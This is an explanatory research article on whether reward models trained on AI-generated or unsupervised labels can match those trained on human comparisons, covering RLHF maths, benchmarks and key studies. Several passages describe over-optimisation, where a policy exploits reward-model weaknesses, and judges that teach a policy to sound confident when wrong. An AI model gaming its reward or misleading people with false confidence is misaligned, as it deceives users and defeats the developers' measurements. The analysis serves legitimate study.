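# Can a reward model trained without human preference data match one trained on human comparisons?

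## Reward models, and what "no human preference data" can mean

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers use it late in a language model's training, when they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this role, until its answers score higher. To build a reward model, they usually show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the reward model on those choices. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. Since about 2022, developers have also tried to replace the human judgments, for instance by having another language model compare the answers. The phrase "no human preference data" covers several quite different arrangements, and whether the resulting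 reward model can match one trained on human comparisons depends in part on which human input was removed.

### How comparisons become a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard published example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstration answers for about 13,000 prompts. After GPT-3 was trained to imitate these, the contractors ranked sets of answers from OpenAI's models for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers, as in the paper's diagram, gives six pairs. The last step used 31,000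 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as the textbook, point out that comparing answers is easier than writing them. Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. That choice provides a single bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the person preferred this answer for the name it gave, its greater length or its polite caveat.

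Some labelling forms record more than a binary choice. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes an early eight-point scale from Anthropic that ran from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Anthropic still reduced each rating to a binary choice before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only judged better than the other one, and both can be wrong.

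The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises the loss

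$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula puts the chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer at 0.82. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the person prefers the Zuma answer, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the gap is about four and a half times as strong. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

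Developers commonly build such a scorer by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and adding a small output layer that produces one number. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the base model has already learned, which matters when the human labels are removed.

The scores also combine many people's preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the training data as the aggregate pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers. It treats the result as a target for optimisation and does not claim that it represents human values accurately. Ouyang and colleagues likewise claim only that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

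The final step trains the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score while it stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy's own starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the reference model, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Suppose the same two answers are the only ones possible, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\tau = 1$. Matching the reference model yields an average reward of 1.25 with no penalty. Always giving the Ramaphosa answer yields 2.0 with a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.31. The best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 82 per cent of the time and scores 1.51 after the penalty.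 With $\tau$ at 0.1, the best policy would give it practically always.

In this example the reward model is right, and the penalty only slows improvement. The penalty is meant to limit the damage when the reward model is wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, a policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, raising its score without improving its answers. This is usually called over-optimisation.

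Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the penalty requires a human judge. The loss takes a chosen answer and a rejected one, and it is computed the same way whether a contractor, a language model or a mechanical edit determined which was which. Replacing the human step is therefore technically easy, but it may still change the scores.

### Why developers want to replace the human step

Cost is the most obvious reason to avoid human preference data. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier language model costs under a cent. With one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts, that is at least $33,000 for human labels and less than $330 for model labels. Human data are also slow to collect. By Lambert's account, a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000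 and delivers in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. The policy changes in the meantime, and preferences work best when they concern answers from the current family of models. Another reason is inconsistency. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic preference data are low in noise and high in bias, though he also warns that human labels can favor long answers, flattery and a good opening line. Finally, some answers are too hard for the available raters to check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation grows more expensive as chains of reasoning lengthen, and that near or above expert difficulty, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

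### Where human judgement can still enter

Human preferences enter a reward model most visibly through labels on its own training pairs, and the phrase "no human preference data" normally rules those labels out. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that uses no annotated preference pairs but learns from the feedback that users give in real conversations. It has no human preference data in the narrow sense, but people supply its training signal, so it belongs with the human-trained models. Human labels can also shape a reward without being used as training data. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, compares two ways to use annotations from two to six people per training prompt. In one, a reward model is trained on the annotations. In the other, a judge model, which is a language model that compares answers, is given the annotations for the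 same prompt when it scores new answers.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Lee and colleagues compared with RLHF, a judge model supplies the preference labels. How much human judgement those labels carry depends on how the judge was trained. Developers who use an ordinary chat model as the judge need no new human labels, but that model has usually been trained with RLHF itself. Its labels then reflect thousands of earlier human choices as well as the model's own tendencies, and the new reward model learns from both.

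People can also write down what they want instead of choosing between answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a judge model applies a list of general principles. Rubric rewards use criteria specific to a single prompt instead. A language model may draft those criteria, but one prompt that Lambert reproduces for writing science rubrics supplies a reference answer as the ideal response. If an expert wrote that answer, the rubric reflects the expert's judgement. Similarly, Yang and colleagues observe that when a rule checks mathematics by comparing an output with a stored solution, human influence remains in the solution stored for each task.

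Human labels are easiest to overlook when they are used only to choose between versions of a system. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer for text about images with "no human preference label". Each training pair consists of a caption from the web and a copy with, say, one colour changed, and the original always counts as better. The scorer reads one internal layer of a frozen model, and the team picked that layer by accuracy on a benchmark with human labels. They disclose this and limit their claim to the training data. Picking one of 36 layers uses far less human information than training on thousands of labelled pairs, but Li and colleagues call the layer the decisive choice, so a little human judgement can have a large effect when it settles an important design decision. A developer who tries ten judge prompts and keeps the one that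 agrees best with human raters is also using human labels this way.

### Four levels of strictness

These entry points order the meanings of "no human preference data" from loosest to strictest. Each level in the table includes the conditions of the levels above it.

| Level | What people no longer supply | What may still come from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparisons or ratings of answers that the reward model learns from or reads | Preference labels behind the judge model; principles, rubrics and reference answers; labels for choosing settings |
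| 2 | Preference labels behind the judge model | Principles, rubrics and reference answers; labels for choosing settings |
| 3 | Principles, rubrics and reference answers | Labels for choosing a prompt, layer or checkpoint; preference labels behind the base model |
| 4 | Labels for choosing settings, and preference labels behind the base model | Ordinary text, the designers' goals and rules, and labels for the final test |

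Most claims to use no human preference data mean only Level 1. A chat model that labels pairs for a new reward model reaches only that level, whether or not its prompt includes a constitution. A judge with no preference training would reach Level 2 if it applied the same constitution.

The caption scorer of Li and colleagues reaches Level 3. No judge model orders the pairs and nobody wrote criteria for the answers, although the researchers decided that an altered caption is worse than its original. The scorer falls short of Level 4 because of the choice of layer and because it is built on a frozen "Instruct" model. That model's makers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so any human preferences in that tuning remain in its weights.

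Other projects also aim for the strict end. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for reward models that score every step of a piece of reasoning. The method needs neither human labels for the steps nor a check of the final answer. The scores come from a language model, so the method's level depends on how that model was made. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a procedure called ICM labels 4,000 seed examples without supervision. A first reward model learns from these and labels the remaining examples, and the final reward model trains on the full set. For comparison, the researchers also trained a counterpart on human labels. This does not lower the method's level, because those labels are not used to train the reward model under test.

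Yang and colleagues use a different scale, from L0 to L4, which tracks who must keep supplying judgements, tasks and environments while training runs. They state that it does not measure how much human knowledge went into the system beforehand. A judge that had learned from a million human comparisons could therefore rank high on their scale, since nobody needs to label anything further, but it would stay at Level 1 on the scale above. This earlier training matters when asking whether human comparisons are dispensable, because a reward model that uses such a judge may match human-trained ones only because the judge learned from human comparisons.

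Human preference data is seldom purely human either. In the full annotation protocol of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators consult search engines and frontier language models before they decide. One of the simpler set-ups in the same paper shows them preference attributes written by a language model. The resulting labels count as human, though a model may have supplied the argument for them. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the newest commercial models is unknown.

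## How a match is measured

A reward model trained without human comparisons can match a human-trained one in three ways. It can pick the same answers as people, score equally well on a benchmark, or produce a policy whose answers people like just as much. The third is the strongest evidence, because reward models exist to train policies. Accuracy is only loosely tied to that purpose. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. But testing the policy requires training it and paying people to judge its answers, so researchers often settle for a cheaper test.

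### Agreement with human labels

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which a judge or reward model picks the answer a person picked. It can rarely reach 100 per cent, because people disagree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 75 per cent of people prefer one answer and 25 per cent prefer the other. A perfect predictor of the majority always picks the more popular answer, so it agrees with a randomly chosen rater 75 per cent of the time. That is the ceiling. Two randomly chosen raters agree when both side with the majority or both side with the minority, which happens less often:

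$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625.$$

The predictor therefore agrees with raters 12.5 percentage points more often than they agree with each other, although its only information is which answer is more popular. If most raters are wrongly swayed by length, the predictor picks the longer answer too. An expert who spots a mistake that most raters miss would agree with them less often on those pairs. For the same reason, the 78 per cent agreement that Lee and colleagues report for their AI labeller can't by itself show that the labeller has better judgement than a person.

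The gap between the ceiling and the rate at which two raters agree also depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If people split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half, the ceiling is still 75 per cent, but two random raters now agree 70.5 per cent of the time. With only one rating per pair, a researcher can't calculate either number.

This problem affects votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and judges, which are chat models prompted to compare answers, on 16,038 of these comparisons by 6,120 people. An ensemble of judges agreed with the users' votes most often, at 68.6 per cent, and the best dedicated reward model reached 66.6 per cent. Both results are nearly perfect if the ceiling for these votes is 70 per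 cent, but well short of it if the ceiling is 85 per cent. Each comparison has only one user's vote, so we can't tell from the data which is true. The ranking is easier to interpret because both results come from the same votes, and it shows that prompted chat models agreed with people slightly more often than a model built for scoring.

### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same agreement rate can teach a reward model very different things. Take first a judge that errs at random, so that each label has a 0.2 chance of being flipped. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, the judge's labels will favour it with probability

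$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Given enough labels, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly for any flip rate below one half. A developer can partly make up for the smaller gap by lowering $\tau$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The main drawback is that it takes roughly three times as many labels to establish which answer people prefer, because the preferred answer's lead over an even split falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

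A judge might instead always pick the answer with the more confident tone. In a simplified example where people always prefer the correct answer, and that answer is also the more confident one on 80 per cent of pairs, this judge agrees with people 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as a judge with random flips. But its errors all fall on the pairs where correctness and tone conflict, so the rule "the confident answer wins" fits every one of its labels, while "the correct answer wins" fits only 80 per cent of them. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to reward tone, and collecting more of them only reinforces this. The policy then learns to sound confident when it is wrong.

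The overall agreement rate does not show this difference. On the pairs where tone and correctness conflict, the random judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the tone judge is never right. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this kind of weakness by varying the style of answers. It covered nearly 40 reward models, and even the leading ones struggled to beat chance when style interfered.

Another check is to look at a judge's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written by judge models with critiques people wrote of the same answers. The team estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique, though some models did worse, including a 7-billion-parameter judge at 44 per cent. Right answers with bad reasoning were rare on mathematics problems. The team's explanation is that a judge with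 only two options can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. The exact percentages are less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro decided whether the critiques matched and the team checked that method on only 49 examples. A critique can also differ from the human one and still be sound.

### Who decides the correct answer on a benchmark

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers with a record of which answer should win. *RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It mostly asks for the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of the 50 per cent expected with two. *JudgeBench* (2024) mainly tests judge models but can also test reward models. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its labels as based on objective correctness.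 Frick and colleagues used their Chatbot Arena votes for half of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Benchmark | Contents | Who or what decided the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 2,985 prompts, two answers each | Labels from two earlier chat benchmarks, with a check by hand; pairs with a known order, such as working and buggy code |
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts in six subjects | Judge models, programs, majority votes among model answers, deliberately altered prompts and human checks, depending on the subject |
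| *RM-Bench* | Pairs that test subtle differences and style | Correctness, in the classification by Malik and colleagues |
| *JudgeBench* | 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | Correctness, carried over from existing datasets |
| PPE, human half, by Frick and colleagues | 16,038 pairs | Votes by Chatbot Arena users |
| PPE, correctness half, by Frick and colleagues | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code |

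Of these, only the human half of PPE directly measures how well a reward model matches the preferences of a broad group of people. The correctness tests measure a useful but different ability, which is recognising a right answer or working code. Frick and colleagues connect the two by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but ordinary raters may not notice the error. In 2024 the reward models also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring only 59 to 64 per cent on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50.

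The labels in RewardBench 2 come from a mix of language models, programs and people. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately, and Malik and colleagues kept the label if both agreed, then spot-checked the results. For off-topic answers, they used a language model to alter the prompt and counted answers to the altered version as wrong. They verified this method but not every item. These two parts contain 970 of the 1,865 prompts, a little over half. People checked every example in mathematics and safety. In the instruction-following part, they confirmed that answers a program had marked correct weren't otherwise poor.

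The factual labels are a particular problem when asking whether AI feedback can replace human feedback. If a judge model makes the same factual error as the two models that set the labels, RewardBench 2 counts the error as a correct answer. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided preference labels because they consider them subjective and wanted to test specific skills. A tie on RewardBench 2 therefore can't establish that two reward models reflect human preferences equally well.

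Benchmarks of this kind don't let the policy search for new answers that the reward model overrates, so they can miss over-optimisation. Two reward models can also tie while making mistakes on different pairs.

### Asking people about the policies

Frick and colleagues ran the more expensive test in September 2024. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from the ranking became the rejected answer. The team trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model during training. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, alongside three unmodified models,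 and collected 12,190 votes.

The best of the nine policies scored 1216 points, against 1178 for the unmodified Llama model. On the Elo-style scale that Chatbot Arena uses, that gap means the policy would win about 55 per cent of direct comparisons with the unmodified model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unmodified model, within the margin of error, so their reward models, though well regarded, brought no measurable improvement in users' judgments.

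Even this test can make two policies look more equal than they are. The experiment had about 190 votes for each pair of policies. If one policy wins exactly half of 190 votes, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 57 per cent. Narrowing that range to 48 to 52 per cent takes about 2,400 votes. Frick and colleagues got more precision by combining each policy's votes against all opponents, but a study that compares only two policies can't do this. The fewer votes such a study has, the larger the difference it could have missed when it reports "no significant difference".

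### When better scores don't give better policies

Frick and colleagues checked which inexpensive test would have best predicted the human votes. Among these leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with less popular policies. The best predictor was plain accuracy on the human half of PPE. Its correlation with the final ranking peaked at 0.80 when they focused on each reward model's weaker categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

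This is decent but limited evidence for testing reward models on human votes. Nine reward models are few for estimating a correlation, and all nine trained the same policy with the same method. The predictor and the outcome also both came from Chatbot Arena votes, so any preference voters had for a certain style would affect both. When the team adjusted the final ranking for style, the human half of PPE predicted it slightly less well, while the correctness half did as well as before.

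RewardBench 2 scores predicted reward models' performance well in best-of-N sampling but poorly in reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers on standard tests. They also trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark.

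A reward model trained on AI feedback could therefore score more than ten points below a human-trained one on RewardBench 2 and still train an equally good policy. It could also score higher and train a worse policy because it started from the wrong base model. A fair comparison between human and AI labels has to start both reward models from the same base model and use them to train the same policy. Malik and colleagues measured their policies with automatic tests, though, so their results don't show what people would have preferred.

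In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found an AI judge more useful for labelling preference data than a reward model built with human annotators, even though the reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2. The reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored 0.839. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a general language model that rated answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and it scored 0.744. When the team used the Skywork scores as labels, the resulting policies were significantly worse, so they chose the Qwen judge. The evidence is thin, because the team mention this as a finding from early experiments and give no figures for it.

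Melikidze and colleagues report figures for their main experiments, in which they used each dataset twice, once to train a reward model and once to train a policy directly with DPO. In one setup, called DeltaQwen, the chosen answer always came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, with no judge.

| Dataset | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average gain on four tests |
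|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Random pairs, labelled by the judge | 0.278 | 0.046 |

DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model of all the methods compared and the best DPO policy. Much of the policy's lead came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, but it still beat the policy trained on random pairs on each of the other three. A developer who judges a preference dataset by the benchmark score of the resulting reward model may therefore discard the dataset that works best for DPO. The result doesn't show that training against an inaccurate reward model can produce a good policy, because the DPO policy never trained against the reward model. DeltaQwen did considerably worse with two other training methods in place of DPO.

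Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for one such gap in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their judge models checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With a smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

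The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight receive 0.8, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the score is accurate. If one answer is rated 7 and another 8, the policy can learn from the difference. The improvements were mostly small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on a set of health questions, and no people took part in the measurement. Three stronger language models voted on which verdicts were accurate, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. Human graders might have reversed some of these small improvements.

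## Comparisons labelled by a language model

The most direct way to do without human comparisons is to have a judge model compare each pair of answers and leave the rest of the RLHF procedure unchanged. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Google DeepMind, describes this method in detail and tests it against human labels, with people rating the finished policies. First released in 2023, the paper is still the main evidence that AI labels can match human ones.

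### From two answers to a reward

The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The judge's next token should be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues take the probability the judge assigns to each token and rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.63 and "2" has 0.27, the first answer gets 0.7 and the second 0.3.

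Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the team ran every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results:

$$p(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{“1”} \mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{“2”} \mid B \text{ first})\big].$$

If the judge gives A 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.6. A judge that always gives 0.9 to the first answer would label each answer 0.5, so a pure position bias produces a tie instead of a wrong label.

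The team also asked the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing, then added that explanation to the prompt and read the two probabilities as before. On summaries, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent, though two examples helped the judge recognise harmful answers.

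The averaged label $p$ then trains the reward model. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary loss for a human choice, which keeps falling as the gap grows. With $p = 0.6$ the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, so the reward model learns to score A only slightly higher. A single human choice doesn't show how close the answers were. Lee and colleagues point out that this step is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one.

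The team then trained the policy against this reward model, with the usual penalty for drifting. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an answer more likely if its score is above a learned estimate of the policy's typical score on that prompt, and less likely if it is below. The judge labels each pair only once, before this stage, which makes it practical to use a large model that takes a lot of compute.

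### Letting the judge score answers during training

A reward model can go out of date while the policy trains. It learned from pairs that earlier models wrote, and the policy's new answers look less and less like them. A developer can retrain the reward model on fresh pairs, but that takes time. Lee and colleagues instead tried what they call direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10, with no separate reward model.

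The prompt for summaries describes 1 as "awful" and 10 as "perfect". The team again read probabilities instead of waiting for a written score, and took the average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

A judge that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 produces a score of 7.5, so two answers that would both get a written "7" can still receive different rewards. The team then rescaled the score to run from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward. The judge must now run on every answer the policy writes during training, which takes more compute, so the team used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge in these experiments.

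### The comparison with human labels

The main experiment covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, the team trained two reward models on the same pairs from an existing set of human comparisons, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 Large. The reward models and the policies all started from versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

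People then ranked the policies' answers, with no option to mark a tie. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each answer as harmful or harmless. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters compared with 132, so the team also estimated the results at equal length.

| What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the baseline | 71% | 73% |
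| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, the policy trained with AI labels beat the one trained with human labels 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on helpful dialogue. Adjusted for length, the figures were 47 and 50 per cent. Neither unadjusted result differs significantly from an even split. The study had about 2,000 items across all its experiments, each rated by three raters. Even a comparison using 500 of them would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so a small disadvantage for AI labels could have gone unnoticed.

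The advantage on harmless dialogue is statistically significant, but raters marked only whether an answer was harmful. A policy that dodged every awkward question would therefore have scored well. The study doesn't report how helpful these answers were.

On human comparisons kept out of training, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred answer more often than the one trained on AI labels in every task. It scored 79.3 per cent against 74.2 on summaries, 76.0 against 67.8 on helpful dialogue, and 72.1 against 69.7 on harmless dialogue. On these figures alone, AI labels fail to match human ones. Lee and colleagues note that the human-trained models had an advantage because they learned from the same kind of labels as the test used.

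A smaller experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. The team had the language model label the summary pairs with two prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The reward model was 77.9 per cent accurate with the simple prompt and 74.2 per cent accurate with the detailed prompt with reasoning, yet people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 per cent of the time. The language model's own agreement with human labels was consistent with that preference, at 78.0 per cent for the detailed prompt and 76.1 per cent for the simple one, but two policies are too few to establish a rule.

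Agreement also depended heavily on the size of the judge:

| Judge, labelling summaries | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% |

The paper compares the 78 per cent with an earlier estimate that human raters agree with each other on 73 to 77 per cent of such pairs. This comparison favours the judge, because the team measured the judge's agreement with human raters only on pairs where the rater had been highly confident, and those are presumably easier than the average pair.

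With the smallest labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the policy beat the baseline on 68 per cent of summaries, not significantly fewer than the 71 per cent achieved with the large labeller. Direct scoring by the same small model produced a policy that beat the baseline 74 per cent of the time on summaries and 66 per cent of the time on helpful dialogue. On summaries, it also beat the policy trained through a reward model 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after adjusting for length. These results look at least as good as those from human labels, but the team never had people compare a directly scored policy with an RLHF policy.

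Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the baseline on 71 per cent of summaries, compared with 74 per cent in the same test when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant.

The PaLM 2 judges had been trained with instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so the experiment was fairly strict, close to Level 2 on the scale introduced earlier. Some human judgement remained, because the team chose each task's prompt by how well its labels agreed with a few thousand human labels, and the harmlessness prompt included two worked comparisons.

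Lee and colleagues also warn that a judge's biases can pass into its labels and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. They recommend that trained human experts remain the "gold standard" in medicine, law and employment.

### Better labels, or a better model to learn from?

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policies it helped to train. Such a policy may improve because comparisons teach it well, or simply because it learns from a more capable model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by asking whether a strong model helps more by comparing answers or by writing them.

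They distinguish the teacher, which writes example answers for the policy to imitate, from the critic, which compares answers. In common open datasets at the time, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4. They reproduced this arrangement with about 46,000 prompts. Each policy first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the remaining prompts, and the policy trained on those comparisons with DPO. For almost every base model, training on the comparisons raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone.

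The gain looked less impressive when GPT-4 also wrote the example answers. Policies that only imitated GPT-4 did as well as or better than those that imitated GPT-3.5 and then trained on GPT-4's comparisons. Training on GPT-4's comparisons after imitating GPT-4 added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude wrote the example answers and labelled the comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the policy directly to the teacher's range. From comparisons between its own answers, the policy learns only which of its mediocre answers are better, even if every label is correct. In the main experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher, which should have eased this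 problem, but the teacher was GPT-3.5, whose answers are still limited as examples.

These experiments contain no human labels, so they can't show that AI labels are worse than human ones. The same model, with the same prompt, served as both critic and evaluator, and no people rated the policies. The authors caution against applying the result to RLHF. A language model can usually write a good answer itself, but people often recognise one more easily than they write one, so human comparisons may add something that human demonstrations lack.

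The results do, though, make a large gain over a poor baseline weaker evidence that the labels are good. Two sets of labels may also tie because either is good enough to correct the same obvious faults. This could apply to the summaries in the study by Lee and colleagues, where the baseline had imitated human-written Reddit summaries. Raters preferred the summaries from each trained policy to the human-written ones about four times out of five. Nobody tested a policy that only imitated summaries by PaLM 2 Large.

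In the helpful-dialogue experiment with direct scoring, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy had no stronger model to learn from. People still preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time. Comparisons or scores from a model can evidently train a policy to give better answers than the model itself gives when asked.

### A tiny labeller with human training

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) uses OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, to label comparisons. Policies trained on its labels matched or beat policies trained on human labels. On one measure, OPT-125M was also a better labeller than a prompted GPT-4.

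But OPT-125M had learned to label from human comparisons, while GPT-4 was only given a prompt. Tao and Li split a dataset in two, trained the small model on the human labels in one part, and used it to label the other. For the Reddit summaries, each part held 46,000 comparisons. In the smallest test on dialogue data, the labeller was trained on one sixteenth of a dataset of about 100,000 human comparisons, or roughly 6,000, and the final policy still came close to the one trained on human labels. The method can save many human labels, but it doesn't show that a reward model can do without them, since the labeller was a small preference model trained on the same kind of data.

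OPT-125M agreed with the human labels only 60.6 per cent of the time, but the policy trained with its labels scored 4.84 on a separate reward model used to measure quality, slightly above the 4.63 achieved with the human labels. When the team instead flipped human labels at random to produce the same rate of disagreement, the policy scored 3.91. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people on pairs where the two answers were about equally good, and a wrong label does little damage there. On 44 per cent of the disputed pairs, the separate reward model gave the higher score to the answer OPT-125M preferred.

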